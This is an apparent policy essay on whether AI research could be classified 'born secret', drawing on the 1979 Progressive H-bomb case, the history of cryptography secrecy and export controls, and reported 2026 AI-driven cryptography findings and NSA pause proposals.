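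According to Zhang and Henderson's Princeton essay on the Act, *AI “Born Secret”?*, Morland combined published material with what he learned from interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees. The government never argued that he had seen classified documents. But the interviews make his article weaker evidence of reconstruction than if he had used only published documents, because people who know a secret can reveal part of it while answering a harmless question. The Nth Country Experiment guarded against this by having its designers communicate through written messages.

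On 27 February the Energy Department received a copy with a request to check its technical accuracy. Officials decided that parts of it were Restricted Data and asked the magazine not to publish it unless it cut and rewrote those parts. The editors refused. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred them from publishing, as he recounts in his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

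The government conceded that some of the article's contents were already public, but argued that the article also contained a core of information nobody had published. It also claimed, more broadly, that the danger lay in presenting "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". On this view, facts that are harmless separately can become a secret when combined, and the government may censor the result.

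This is a plausible description of research. Officials reasoned the same way when they blacked out the Nth Country Experiment's list of unclassified publications. But a law based on this idea is hard to obey, because a writer may break it by combining sources that are each legal to consult. The magazine argued that the Act gave ordinary citizens no fair notice of what was secret. Goodale (1979) noted in *‘Born Classified’*, a column written while the case was before Warren, that the government did not have to show that anyone had ever classified or leaked the information.

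The editors also relied on a Second World War espionage case. A man named Heine had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany from magazines, technical catalogues, talks with factory workers and exhibits at the New York World's Fair. An appeals court overturned his espionage conviction in 1945 because anyone willing to take the trouble could lawfully have collected the same information. Government lawyers answered that the most important parts of Morland's article had no such public source.

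### Judge Warren's injunction

Warren had hoped for a compromise. The magazine's lawyer told him the editors would not negotiate over their right to a free press, and Warren regretted having to decide a case "which may well establish a dangerous precedent", according to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). On 26 March he granted a preliminary injunction, which barred publication until the court could decide the case fully.

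Warren conceded that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and a group of imaginative scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country develop one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He also found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and credited Morland with skill in recognising which facts mattered. He saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

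The main obstacle to an injunction was a 1971 Supreme Court decision that had let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren answered that the Pentagon Papers were history, and more likely to embarrass the government than to endanger the country. The government's lawyers stressed that two of the justices in 1971 had given great weight to the lack of any law passed by Congress authorising such an injunction, whereas the Atomic Energy Act did authorise one.

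Warren then turned to a 1931 decision in which the Supreme Court had said that the government could stop a newspaper from printing troop movements in wartime. He considered the article comparable because a nuclear war could begin without warning. He also weighed the damage to press freedom if he wrongly stopped the article against the enormous number of deaths that might follow if he wrongly allowed it.

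The comparison with troop movements is the weakest part of this reasoning. An enemy who reads when a troopship sails can sink it the same week, but a country that read Morland's article would still have needed years of work, as Warren's remarks about industry imply. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart had required "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Warren said the article met this standard, but he described only a possible head start for an unnamed country.

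Warren also read the statute in the government's favor. The Act forbids people to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data but doesn't mention publishing. Warren held that publishing counted, although two law professors, Harold Edgar and Benno Schmidt, had searched the Act's legislative history and found nothing that settled the question. Zhang and Henderson add that once the government had shown that the information could do harm, he seems to have treated the editors' "reason to believe" in harm as proved, without separately asking what they believed.

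### Open shelves, sworn statements and a letter

In May Dimitri Rotow, one of the amateur bomb designers of the 1970s, found official reports on hydrogen weapons on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. He was working for the American Civil Liberties Union, which was helping with the defence. The government said someone had declassified the reports by mistake, and on 15 June Warren refused to lift the injunction.

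The refusal has a legal logic, because information is Restricted Data on account of its subject, however a clerk stamps the document. Eric Fygi, a lawyer at the Energy Department, later told the House inquiry he doubted that the department could reverse a proper decision to declassify, since such a decision can release thousands of documents. He did not think that clerical errors had the same effect. Either way, anyone who had read the reports in the library already knew what they said.

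After the case ended, *At Last*, an editorial in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, said the supposed secrets had been available in several public libraries, scientific journals and an encyclopedia. Warren had found ideas in Morland's article that he could not find in public sources. Both could have been right if the individual facts were public and Morland was the first to publish them together.

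The government also had to persuade the court that the article was accurate, since a wrong description of the bomb would have helped nobody. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, swore that Morland's account was generally correct. Jack Rosengren, a weapons consultant to the Energy Department, swore that it went far beyond anything published before. The government filed both statements publicly, although the Energy Department's rules forbade its weapons experts to confirm or deny the accuracy of such articles.

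Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre, wrote to Senator John Glenn in April asking for an investigation into this release of secrets. Officials classified their letter and declassified it only the day before a congressional hearing in March 1980.

The magazine asked for a fast appeal. On 2 July the Supreme Court refused to order one because the magazine had been slow to file its papers. Two justices dissented. The appeals court in Chicago did not hear the case until 13 September.

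On 27 August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent a letter about hydrogen bomb design to members of Congress and several newspapers. The letter disclosed substantially the same Restricted Data as Morland's article. The Energy Department tried to warn each recipient that the contents were secret. On 15 September the Justice Department obtained a restraining order against *The Daily Californian*, a student-oriented paper in Berkeley. After learning of the order, *The Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin newspaper, printed the letter on 16 September.

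The government abandoned the case on 17 September. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed it on 1 October without ruling on any of the arguments. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. Under a settlement a year later, the government promised not to prosecute anyone in connection with the case, and the court released about 95 per cent of the papers it had kept sealed. The defendants had to pay their own legal costs of about $250,000.

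### How the rule failed

The government's lawsuit drew attention to the secret. It turned an article in a small political magazine into national news and showed readers that the article was worth studying. Other people then began to write about the same subject, and officials made matters worse by classifying some of what they wrote. National publications printed the Argonne scientists' letter and one of Hansen's in full while both were still classified. Duane Sewell, the department's Assistant Secretary for Defense Programs, eventually told a reporter that the department was no longer trying to control the letters.

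The filings did a different kind of damage, because in them the Secretary of Defense confirmed Morland's guess under oath. Without that confirmation, a foreign weapons designer who read Morland's article would have had to decide whether a journalist with no weapons training had got it right.

Sewell said that the department and the Justice Department had judged Rosengren's statement to be unclassified before filing it. That answers the charge of carelessness, but the statement still told readers that Morland was right. Any government that asks a judge to block such an article risks confirming it, because it has to give a reason for the injunction. It can reduce the damage by filing under seal, as the government did with many other documents in this case. A company can avoid the problem by staying silent about outsiders' guesses.

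An injunction also binds only the people it names and those acting with them. The government knew of Morland's article because someone had sent officials a copy, and it had no power to inspect private writing in advance. It could trace the people to whom Hansen had written, but *The Madison Press Connection* was not among them, and the newspaper needed only one copy of the letter and one day to publish it. At the 1980 hearing, Representative Paul McCloskey pointed out while questioning officials that the law had not suppressed the information.

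No higher court decided whether Warren was right, because the government dropped the case four days after the appeals court heard argument. It thereby avoided a ruling that might have gone against it. It is therefore unsettled whether the Act covers private work from open sources, and whether the Constitution would allow that. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion continues to provide precedent, while the House committee called its value as precedent unclear. Zhang and Henderson point out that it is not binding, so another judge may find it persuasive but is free to ignore it.

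### The case for the rule

The Energy Department did not accept that the rule had failed. In June 1980 it told the House inquiry that the Act had been an effective legal tool because judges had enforced it against both publishers. It blamed the outcome on "unfortunate factual developments" and opposed any major change. It is odd to judge a secrecy law by its court orders rather than by whether the secret was kept. But no court has struck the rule down, and Congress has not narrowed the definition. In 2012 Congress strengthened the protection of some design information.

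The rule may also work mainly on people who never go to court. When McCloskey suggested that the threat of the law was a stronger weapon than the law itself, Fygi answered that this "may very well be true". *Scientific American* gave way in 1950 without a lawsuit, and so did the centrifuge companies. *The Progressive* is well known partly because its editors were unusually stubborn. Writers who quietly drop a project leave no record, so counting famous failures makes the rule look weaker than it is. Nobody knows how many articles the Act has prevented, or whether they contained anything dangerous.

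The injunction delayed publication. Warren first restrained the magazine on 9 March, and Hansen's letter appeared in print 191 days later, on 16 September. A six-month delay would matter a great deal for keeping a troopship's movements secret, but very little for a country planning a hydrogen bomb, because it would first have to build an atomic bomb to set it off. During those six months, the government had also confirmed to every such country that the article was correct.

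Defenders can also point out that few countries have built hydrogen bombs. Five had tested one by 1979. Since then only India and North Korea have said that they have, and many specialists doubt India's claim. However, secrecy is only one possible reason. Bomb material is scarce, and most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The House committee observed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 controls nuclear material and does not try to control information, which the committee saw as conceding that the know-how for atomic bombs was already public.

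The information in Morland's article has been in print since 1979, so its secrecy cannot explain why so few countries have built hydrogen bombs since then. If anything, the small number suggests the government overestimated the harm the article would do. But Morland described only the general principles. Far more detailed design information is still secret, and the Act may well have helped keep it that way.

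## Attempts to keep cryptography research secret, from the 1970s to December 2026

Cryptography, the study of codes and how to break them, is the nearest precedent for classifying AI know-how because its discoveries are mathematics and software. Unlike a hydrogen bomb, they need no scarce material. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict cryptography research through patent law, voluntary review and export licences. The issue returned in late 2026, when two AI companies said they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

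### Public-key encryption, invented twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering keys safely was a heavy burden for governments and armies. In 1969 James Ellis, who worked for the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, thought of a way to avoid sharing a secret key. The recipient would create two related keys and publish one of them. Anyone could encrypt a message with the public key, but only the recipient could decrypt it with the other. In January 1970 Ellis showed in an internal report that this was possible in principle, but he had no practical method.

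Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had joined GCHQ that September, found one in November 1973. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the result is very hard. The recipient picks two primes, p and q, and publishes their product n and another number, e. To encrypt a message m (a number smaller than n), the sender computes

c = the remainder when mᵉ is divided by n

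The recipient uses p and q to calculate a private number, d, which reverses the process:

m = the remainder when cᵈ is divided by n

With p = 3 and q = 11, for example, n is 33, and the recipient can use e = 3 and d = 7. The message 4 is encrypted as 31, because 4³ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. To decrypt it, the recipient divides 31⁷ by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who could factor n could also calculate d. Factoring is easy for 33 but was far from feasible for the large numbers Cocks had in mind.

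Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, then found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. GCHQ kept all of this secret while American academics were making the same discoveries.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of a public key | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
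| Encryption with two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, January 1974; simpler version, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months; 3 months for the simpler version |

The American version of Cocks's method is known as RSA, after its inventors' initials. The main difference is that the recipient chooses the exponent e, which Cocks had set equal to the modulus n. GCHQ revealed its work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

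This case is better evidence of reconstruction than most of the AI cases, because the Americans had no product to study and, as far as anyone has shown, no hint that the British had succeeded. GCHQ's papers also show that the outsiders found essentially the same methods. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, independently reached a related idea in 1974, so more than one outside group was close.

Another cryptographic secret lasted much longer. In 1974, IBM researchers designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard discovered a powerful attack on ciphers of that type and strengthened their design against it. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government communications, IBM did not explain its design choices. Eli Biham and Shamir published the technique, differential cryptanalysis, in 1990. Don Coppersmith,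 one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that the company had known about it since 1974.

Outsiders therefore took about three years to match Cocks and about sixteen to match IBM. Nobody outside the agencies can tell whether either figure is typical, because outsiders don't know how many of the agencies' discoveries are still secret.

### Secrecy orders

Ordinary classification does not usually cover a private inventor's ideas, but the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep an invention secret if the inventor applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows applications of possible military interest to the defence agencies. If an agency head believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order, and it cannot lift the order until the agency agrees. The inventor cannot get a patent while the order is in force.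 An inventor who discloses the invention can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

In 1950, a Navy patent lawyer explained to Congress why some patent applications should be kept secret, using the example of a copper-based paint that let warships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed. He said he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to analyse and copy it "within any reasonable time", but the patent application told "the complete story". AI companies rely on the same difference between a product and the instructions for making it when they sell access to a model and withhold the training method.

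The House Committee on Government Operations examined the system of patent secrecy orders in 1980 and found very little supervision. Agency heads had delegated the decision to subordinates, and the standard for imposing an order was looser than the one for classifying government documents. No court had reviewed whether an order was appropriate or whether the Invention Secrecy Act violated the First Amendment. Inventors had a right to compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders, and had denied ten of them.

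A secrecy order could also remain in force after the invention was declassified. In 1963 the government imposed one on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft. The tiles were also classified, and by 1970 the manufacturer had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap, which the Air Force expected would cost about $650,000 to destroy. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, but the secrecy order remained in force until February 1975.

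The number of secrecy orders in force peaked at 6,149 at the end of 1958 and then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for twenty years, according to the committee. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) put it at 5,321 at the end of the 2012 fiscal year, and by the early 2020s it was around 6,000. By this measure the system is about as strong as it was at its 1958 peak, but many of the orders cover applications from the government and its contractors, who already work under secrecy rules.

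Academic cryptographers were harder to control. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the government issued a secrecy order that barred him from discussing his research. The university's chancellor protested publicly, the press covered the story, and the government withdrew the order in June. That spring the government had also imposed a secrecy order on a voice scrambler designed by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle. It withdrew that order in October after similar publicity.

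In January 1987 the US government ordered Shamir and two colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel not to disclose their method for proving one's identity without revealing the secret that proves it. All three were foreigners working outside the US, and they had already lectured on the method in several countries. The government withdrew the order within weeks.

Researchers can easily avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by publishing before they apply for a patent. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's method appeared in *Scientific American* in August 1977, and MIT applied for the patent that December, by which time a secrecy order would have been pointless. An inventor who doesn't want a patent never has to submit anything. The Act can restrain companies that need patents or government contracts, but it has almost no effect on academics who mainly want to publish. It also would not apply to AI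 companies that keep their training methods as trade secrets.

### Review by request

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the IEEE, an engineers' association, that publishing cryptography papers might violate export law. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for several months. At a conference that October, Hellman followed the advice of Stanford's lawyers and presented his students' work himself so that the students would not take the legal risk.

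The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wanted a more regular arrangement, and the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group of academics and NSA staff. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication, and the agency would point out anything it considered dangerous, but authors would be free to ignore its advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that restraints would damage research and weaken the protection of civilian data.

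Many researchers took part, and the NSA seldom asked for changes. The arrangement let the agency see some research early and avoided more public disputes like Davida's, but there is little sign that it kept important results secret. It did not bind foreigners or Americans who declined to take part, and cryptography research was growing quickly in both groups.

Even a company's cooperation did not always keep research secret. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by Merkle, who by then worked at the company's Palo Alto laboratory. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But copies had already gone to other readers, and as with Hansen's letter about the hydrogen bomb, a single copy was enough to make the contents public. John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner for free access to cryptography, obtained one and posted it on the internet.

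Gregory Breit's wartime committee had worked on the same voluntary principle, but in a much smaller field.

### Export licences and Daniel Bernstein

For most of the Cold War, American export rules treated encryption as a munition, so sending it abroad required a licence. In practice the government also applied the rules to publishing source code (the human-readable text of a program) on the internet, because foreigners could read it there.

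Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle. It used a few lines of mathematics to turn a hash function, a routine that computes a fingerprint of a file, into a cipher. US export rules did not restrict hash functions, but they classed encryption programs as munitions. In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle and a paper about it, and officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995.

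The court had to decide whether source code is speech. The government argued that it was regulating what the program could do, not the ideas it expressed. Bernstein's lawyers answered that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another, as mathematicians use equations. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed with Bernstein in 1996 and held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government moved encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, and she ruled against those too.

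In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld her decision, two to one. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence almost at will, with no firm deadline and no prompt review by a judge. The dissenting judge argued that source code is mainly a way to control a computer.

That ruling did not become a lasting precedent, because the full appeals court withdrew it in September 1999 to rehear the case. In January 2000, the government relaxed its rules to let people post publicly available source code after notifying officials, and a judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003. As in the *Progressive* case, the government changed course before a higher court could settle the constitutional question. In 2000, a different appeals court held in a suit by the law professor Peter Junger that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide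 whether the export rules were lawful.

Export licensing affected products more than knowledge. In the 1990s American companies sold foreign customers weakened software, typically with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on his institute's computers. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys, so the policy was still making ordinary users less secure long after it ended.

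The rules did not stop the spread of source code. They exempted printed books, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of the encryption program PGP and rebuilt it without breaking American law. By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption, and American companies complained that they were losing business with no benefit to security. That pressure probably did as much as Bernstein's lawsuit to change the rules.

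### What officials and companies confirmed in December 2026

On 2 December 2026, ONCD (the White House's cyber office), NSA, and CISA (which protects civilian networks) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, NSA told operators of national security systems, which handle classified and other sensitive government information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

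Neither announcement named the affected systems. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed the call that day.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave more details in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards. The companies said they had reported their findings promptly and consulted the government about what to disclose and when.

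They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technical officer, then told the Financial Times that it was new and valid and posed no immediate threat (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). His statement makes it very unlikely that the companies were exaggerating to advertise their models, but specialists without access still can't check the work.

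These undisclosed findings are easily confused with the papers Anthropic published on 30 November about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The companies say the two are unrelated. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that outside cryptographers judged the lattice papers interesting but no threat to encryption in use. Soghoian also points out that in its 3 December statement, NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards but did not appear to discuss the undisclosed findings.

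According to the joint statement, the two companies reached results of this kind separately, without sharing their work, as Cocks and the inventors of RSA did. This matters a great deal for secrecy. But the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, and without the dates nobody can calculate how long the first finder was ahead. The companies probably had similar models, which makes parallel discovery more likely.

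### What rests on unnamed sources

On 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI had paused work on possible cryptographic breakthroughs, and on 3 December The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work at the NSA's behest. Nobody at the NSA or the companies has publicly confirmed that the agency had them stop.

Two more reports followed on 6 December. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article that does not identify its sources, VandeHei (2026) reports that the companies had been in private talks with the administration since summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. VandeHei writes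 that it is unclear whether all of them did, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

Reuters was more specific about the pauses, citing two people familiar with the matter. Its story, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. It also reported that Google's work had come almost to a standstill in November. Only one of the two sources said that Anthropic's pause was in October.

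The same sources described three proposals that the NSA had shared with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding from AI-backed code-breaking.

Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to its questions, and OpenAI referred it to the joint statement. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* for The Next Web and noted that the outlet had not independently verified it.

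Some later descriptions go further than the reporting. Soghoian writes that the NSA "has already shut down" the research, but Reuters's sources said it was paused at the agency's request. One part of the second proposal is partly confirmed, because OpenAI and Anthropic have announced restrictions of that kind, but they did not say that the NSA had demanded them.

In a podcast released on the same Sunday as the Reuters report, OpenAI's Sam Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies do such work and who sees the results. He did not confirm the pause or the proposals in the remarks Reuters quoted.

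The first look would resemble the voluntary review of 1981, with AI companies in place of professors. The NSA has an easier job this time in one respect, because a handful of companies own the most capable American models and all want good relations with the government. A clearance requirement would be much more drastic. Reuters notes that the government often requires private employees who do sensitive government work to hold clearances, but has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

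### The case for a temporary hold

Computer security researchers often withhold the details of a flaw until its owner has had time to fix it. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. This argument applies well to weaknesses in mathematics used by many systems, because no single company can fix all of those systems.

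A temporary hold is also much less ambitious than born-secret law, because it only has to last until people have replaced the vulnerable systems. After that, the method would be of little use against new messages. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have moved their own migration up from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. GCHQ kept its lead over the inventors of RSA for more than three years, so a method can stay secret long enough for a migration on that schedule.

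Other organisations will take longer to migrate than the two AI companies. The NSA warns that the cryptography in some hardware is hard or impossible to update after purchase, so owners may have to replace the equipment. A hold that had to continue until the final old device was gone could last so many years that it would no longer be temporary. Its supporters would need to decide in advance how much migration is enough to end it.

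The NSA also says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Replacing the encryption will not protect messages they have already copied. A hold still helps, because many secrets lose value with age, but it cannot help with information that must stay private for decades.

The warning of 2 December weakened the hold by revealing that there was something to find. Ellis's successors at GCHQ had the advantage that nobody outside knew this about their work. Every capable laboratory now knows that AI has found weaknesses in cryptography currently in use, and within days outsiders began trying to infer the details from the official guidance. Groves had faced the same problem after Hiroshima. Officials could hardly have avoided it this time, since they had to give organisations a reason to spend money on an urgent replacement.

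### Whether anyone can monopolise mathematics

Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort was doomed, because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, argues that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI cite her for the point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

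History mostly supports Soghoian about the long run. Americans independently rediscovered all of GCHQ's public-key methods in under seven years, and in July 2026 two teams using the same AI model solved an open problem in quantum encryption within hours of each other. But IBM's technique stayed secret for sixteen years, and a temporary hold only has to keep a method from the other side until the affected systems are replaced.

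One of Reuters's sources mentioned estimates that China's best models are only 90 days behind the American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their plans almost seven months before the end of June 2027, when they expected to finish switching. If the 90-day estimate is right, a foreign laboratory could have a model as capable as the ones that found the weaknesses before even these two companies have finished. Other estimates of the gap are longer, and a comparable model does not guarantee the same discovery, because someone also has to choose the problem and pay for the computing.

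The objection is stronger against pausing research than against withholding existing results. Keeping an attack secret denies it to adversaries who have not found it, but stopping the search also denies defenders any warning about other weaknesses, which remain whether or not Americans look for them. One of Reuters's sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. That would be about two-thirds of a 90-day lead.

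Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, cites the Clipper Chip as an example of what outside testing can find. The Clinton administration proposed the chip in 1993. It would have encrypted communications while government agencies held spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it, and the administration eventually abandoned the plan. If such work had required a clearance, the government could have decided who was allowed to look for the flaw.

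Giving the NSA the first look also creates a conflict of interest. The agency protects American systems but also breaks foreign ones, and an undisclosed weakness helps it break them. Castro recalls that documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed the NSA's secret efforts to undermine encryption, including its influence over a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST later withdrew. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses the AI companies found. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that, but the possibility makes some cryptographers reluctant to trust the NSA with their discoveries.

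Clearances would cause trouble for the companies' foreign staff. Reuters reports that companies would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve key research for Americans. One source said that the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. Those researchers could move to a laboratory outside the United States, where the NSA would have no right to see their work first.

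## What born-secret treatment of AI know-how would require

A born-secret law for AI know-how would go much further than the NSA's reported proposals on research into codes, because it would make methods of building advanced models secret from the moment anyone thought of them. In a December 2024 podcast interview, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said Biden administration officials had told him that the government took whole areas of physics out of public research in the nuclear era and could do the same with the mathematics behind AI. This is his account of a private conversation with officials he did not name. The administration's export rule on model weights, issued in January 2025, exempted published weights, according to *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

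A born-secret law for AI would need:

1. authority from Congress
2. a definition of what is secret
3. a rule for information that is already public
4. clearances for the people who do the work
5. reviews fast enough for the field
6. some hold over foreign developers and those who publish their weights
7. ways to detect and punish violations

It would also have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment.

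### Authority from Congress

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether the US government could lawfully classify AI research, and find that no agency currently has the power to do so. They work at two organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and regard classification as sound policy.

Two recent Supreme Court decisions make it risky to stretch an old law to cover AI. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to settle a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI regulation is such a question, because private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

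President Biden based part of his 2023 AI order on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Mark and Scher think that law is a weak basis for classification, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict information. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 does not claim a power to restrict information either. It expressly rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026). An analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute authorizing it.

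Mark and Scher consider the Atomic Energy Act a usable precedent mainly because Congress has passed a law of this kind before. The Act covers research outside government, including in universities, and restricts information without requiring an official's decision. It also provides for declassification, and a government that copied it could use existing enforcement procedures.

Mark and Scher suggest that the Act may have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, since only nine countries have them and there are no widely publicised reports of anyone else possessing one. But they acknowledge that a bomb also requires materials the public can't easily get, while AI has much lower physical barriers. They infer that AI therefore has an even greater need for a robust classification scheme. This difference also weakens the precedent, because secrecy about bombs was always backed by control of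 plutonium and enriched uranium.

### Nuclear secrets inside a model

The Act may already apply to some AI models, though not because of how developers trained the models. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model whose output explains how to build a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the explanation from public sources. If users could extract such information from published weights, the weights themselves might be born secret. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

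Intent matters for the criminal penalties. Zhang and Henderson think a court could presume, as Judge Warren seemed to in the *Progressive* case, that AI developers had reason to expect harm, especially those that have publicly warned that their models might help people build weapons. This would give companies a reason to stop publishing such warnings.

The theory is untested, and the Energy Department's 1998 regulation limits it. While that regulation stands, a private company's model would not become secret until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary said so in writing.

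The Act could also displace state laws. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons their models helped create, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson point out that the Atomic Energy Act has no clause preserving state laws on the same subject, so federal law might have overridden the nuclear part of the bill. They want the federal government to publish clear thresholds and give smaller developers a way to have their models checked.

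None of this makes AI methods secret. DeepSeek's training method for R1 contains nothing about nuclear weapons, so the Act does not cover it. A developer could remove all weapon design information from a model and still publish exactly how it trained the model.

### Defining the secret

A definition by topic would be closest to the one in the Atomic Energy Act. Congress could restrict "all data concerning" the training of advanced AI models, but those words would cover university courses and much of the published literature. A narrow definition would reveal the method it was meant to protect. If Congress had restricted "reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers" in 2023, every competitor would have learned from the law what to try.

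Officials could put the details in classified guidance instead, but then outsiders would not know what they were forbidden to publish. Theodore Kenyon made the same complaint about nuclear power in 1957.

A definition by capability would restrict any method that produces a model above some level of performance. This matches the danger more closely, but nobody knows what a method can do until someone has tried it at scale. DeepSeek's reasoning method failed in early trials on small models, so this definition would have restricted it only once it worked on a larger one.

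The Energy Department already exempts new ways of enriching uranium from classification until they show promise. A similar rule for AI would leave most academic research unclassified, but researchers might publish a method before anyone knew it was powerful.

Computing power is the easiest of the three to measure. Biden's order required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's estimates put both R1 and o1 below that threshold. A much lower threshold would cover more methods, but also far more developers. Barnett's list of pretraining innovations suggests that even a limit of eight H100 chips would miss about half of them.

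Any of these definitions would need frequent revision. Mark and Scher expect that capability measures will have to change within months, and courts can strike down an agency's rules as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency can't explain them from the evidence.

### Information that is already public

Under the Atomic Energy Act, a weapon secret remains Restricted Data even after someone outside the government publishes it. Export rules, by contrast, generally exempt published software and technology.

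Both approaches would cause problems in AI. Under the first, an American researcher could commit a crime by explaining a method that anyone can read about in a Chinese company's paper. Under the second, a single publication anywhere would end a method's secrecy. A compromise could restrict only methods discovered after the law took effect and lift the restriction once they appeared abroad. That would be fairer, but a foreign company could still end American secrecy around a method by publishing it.

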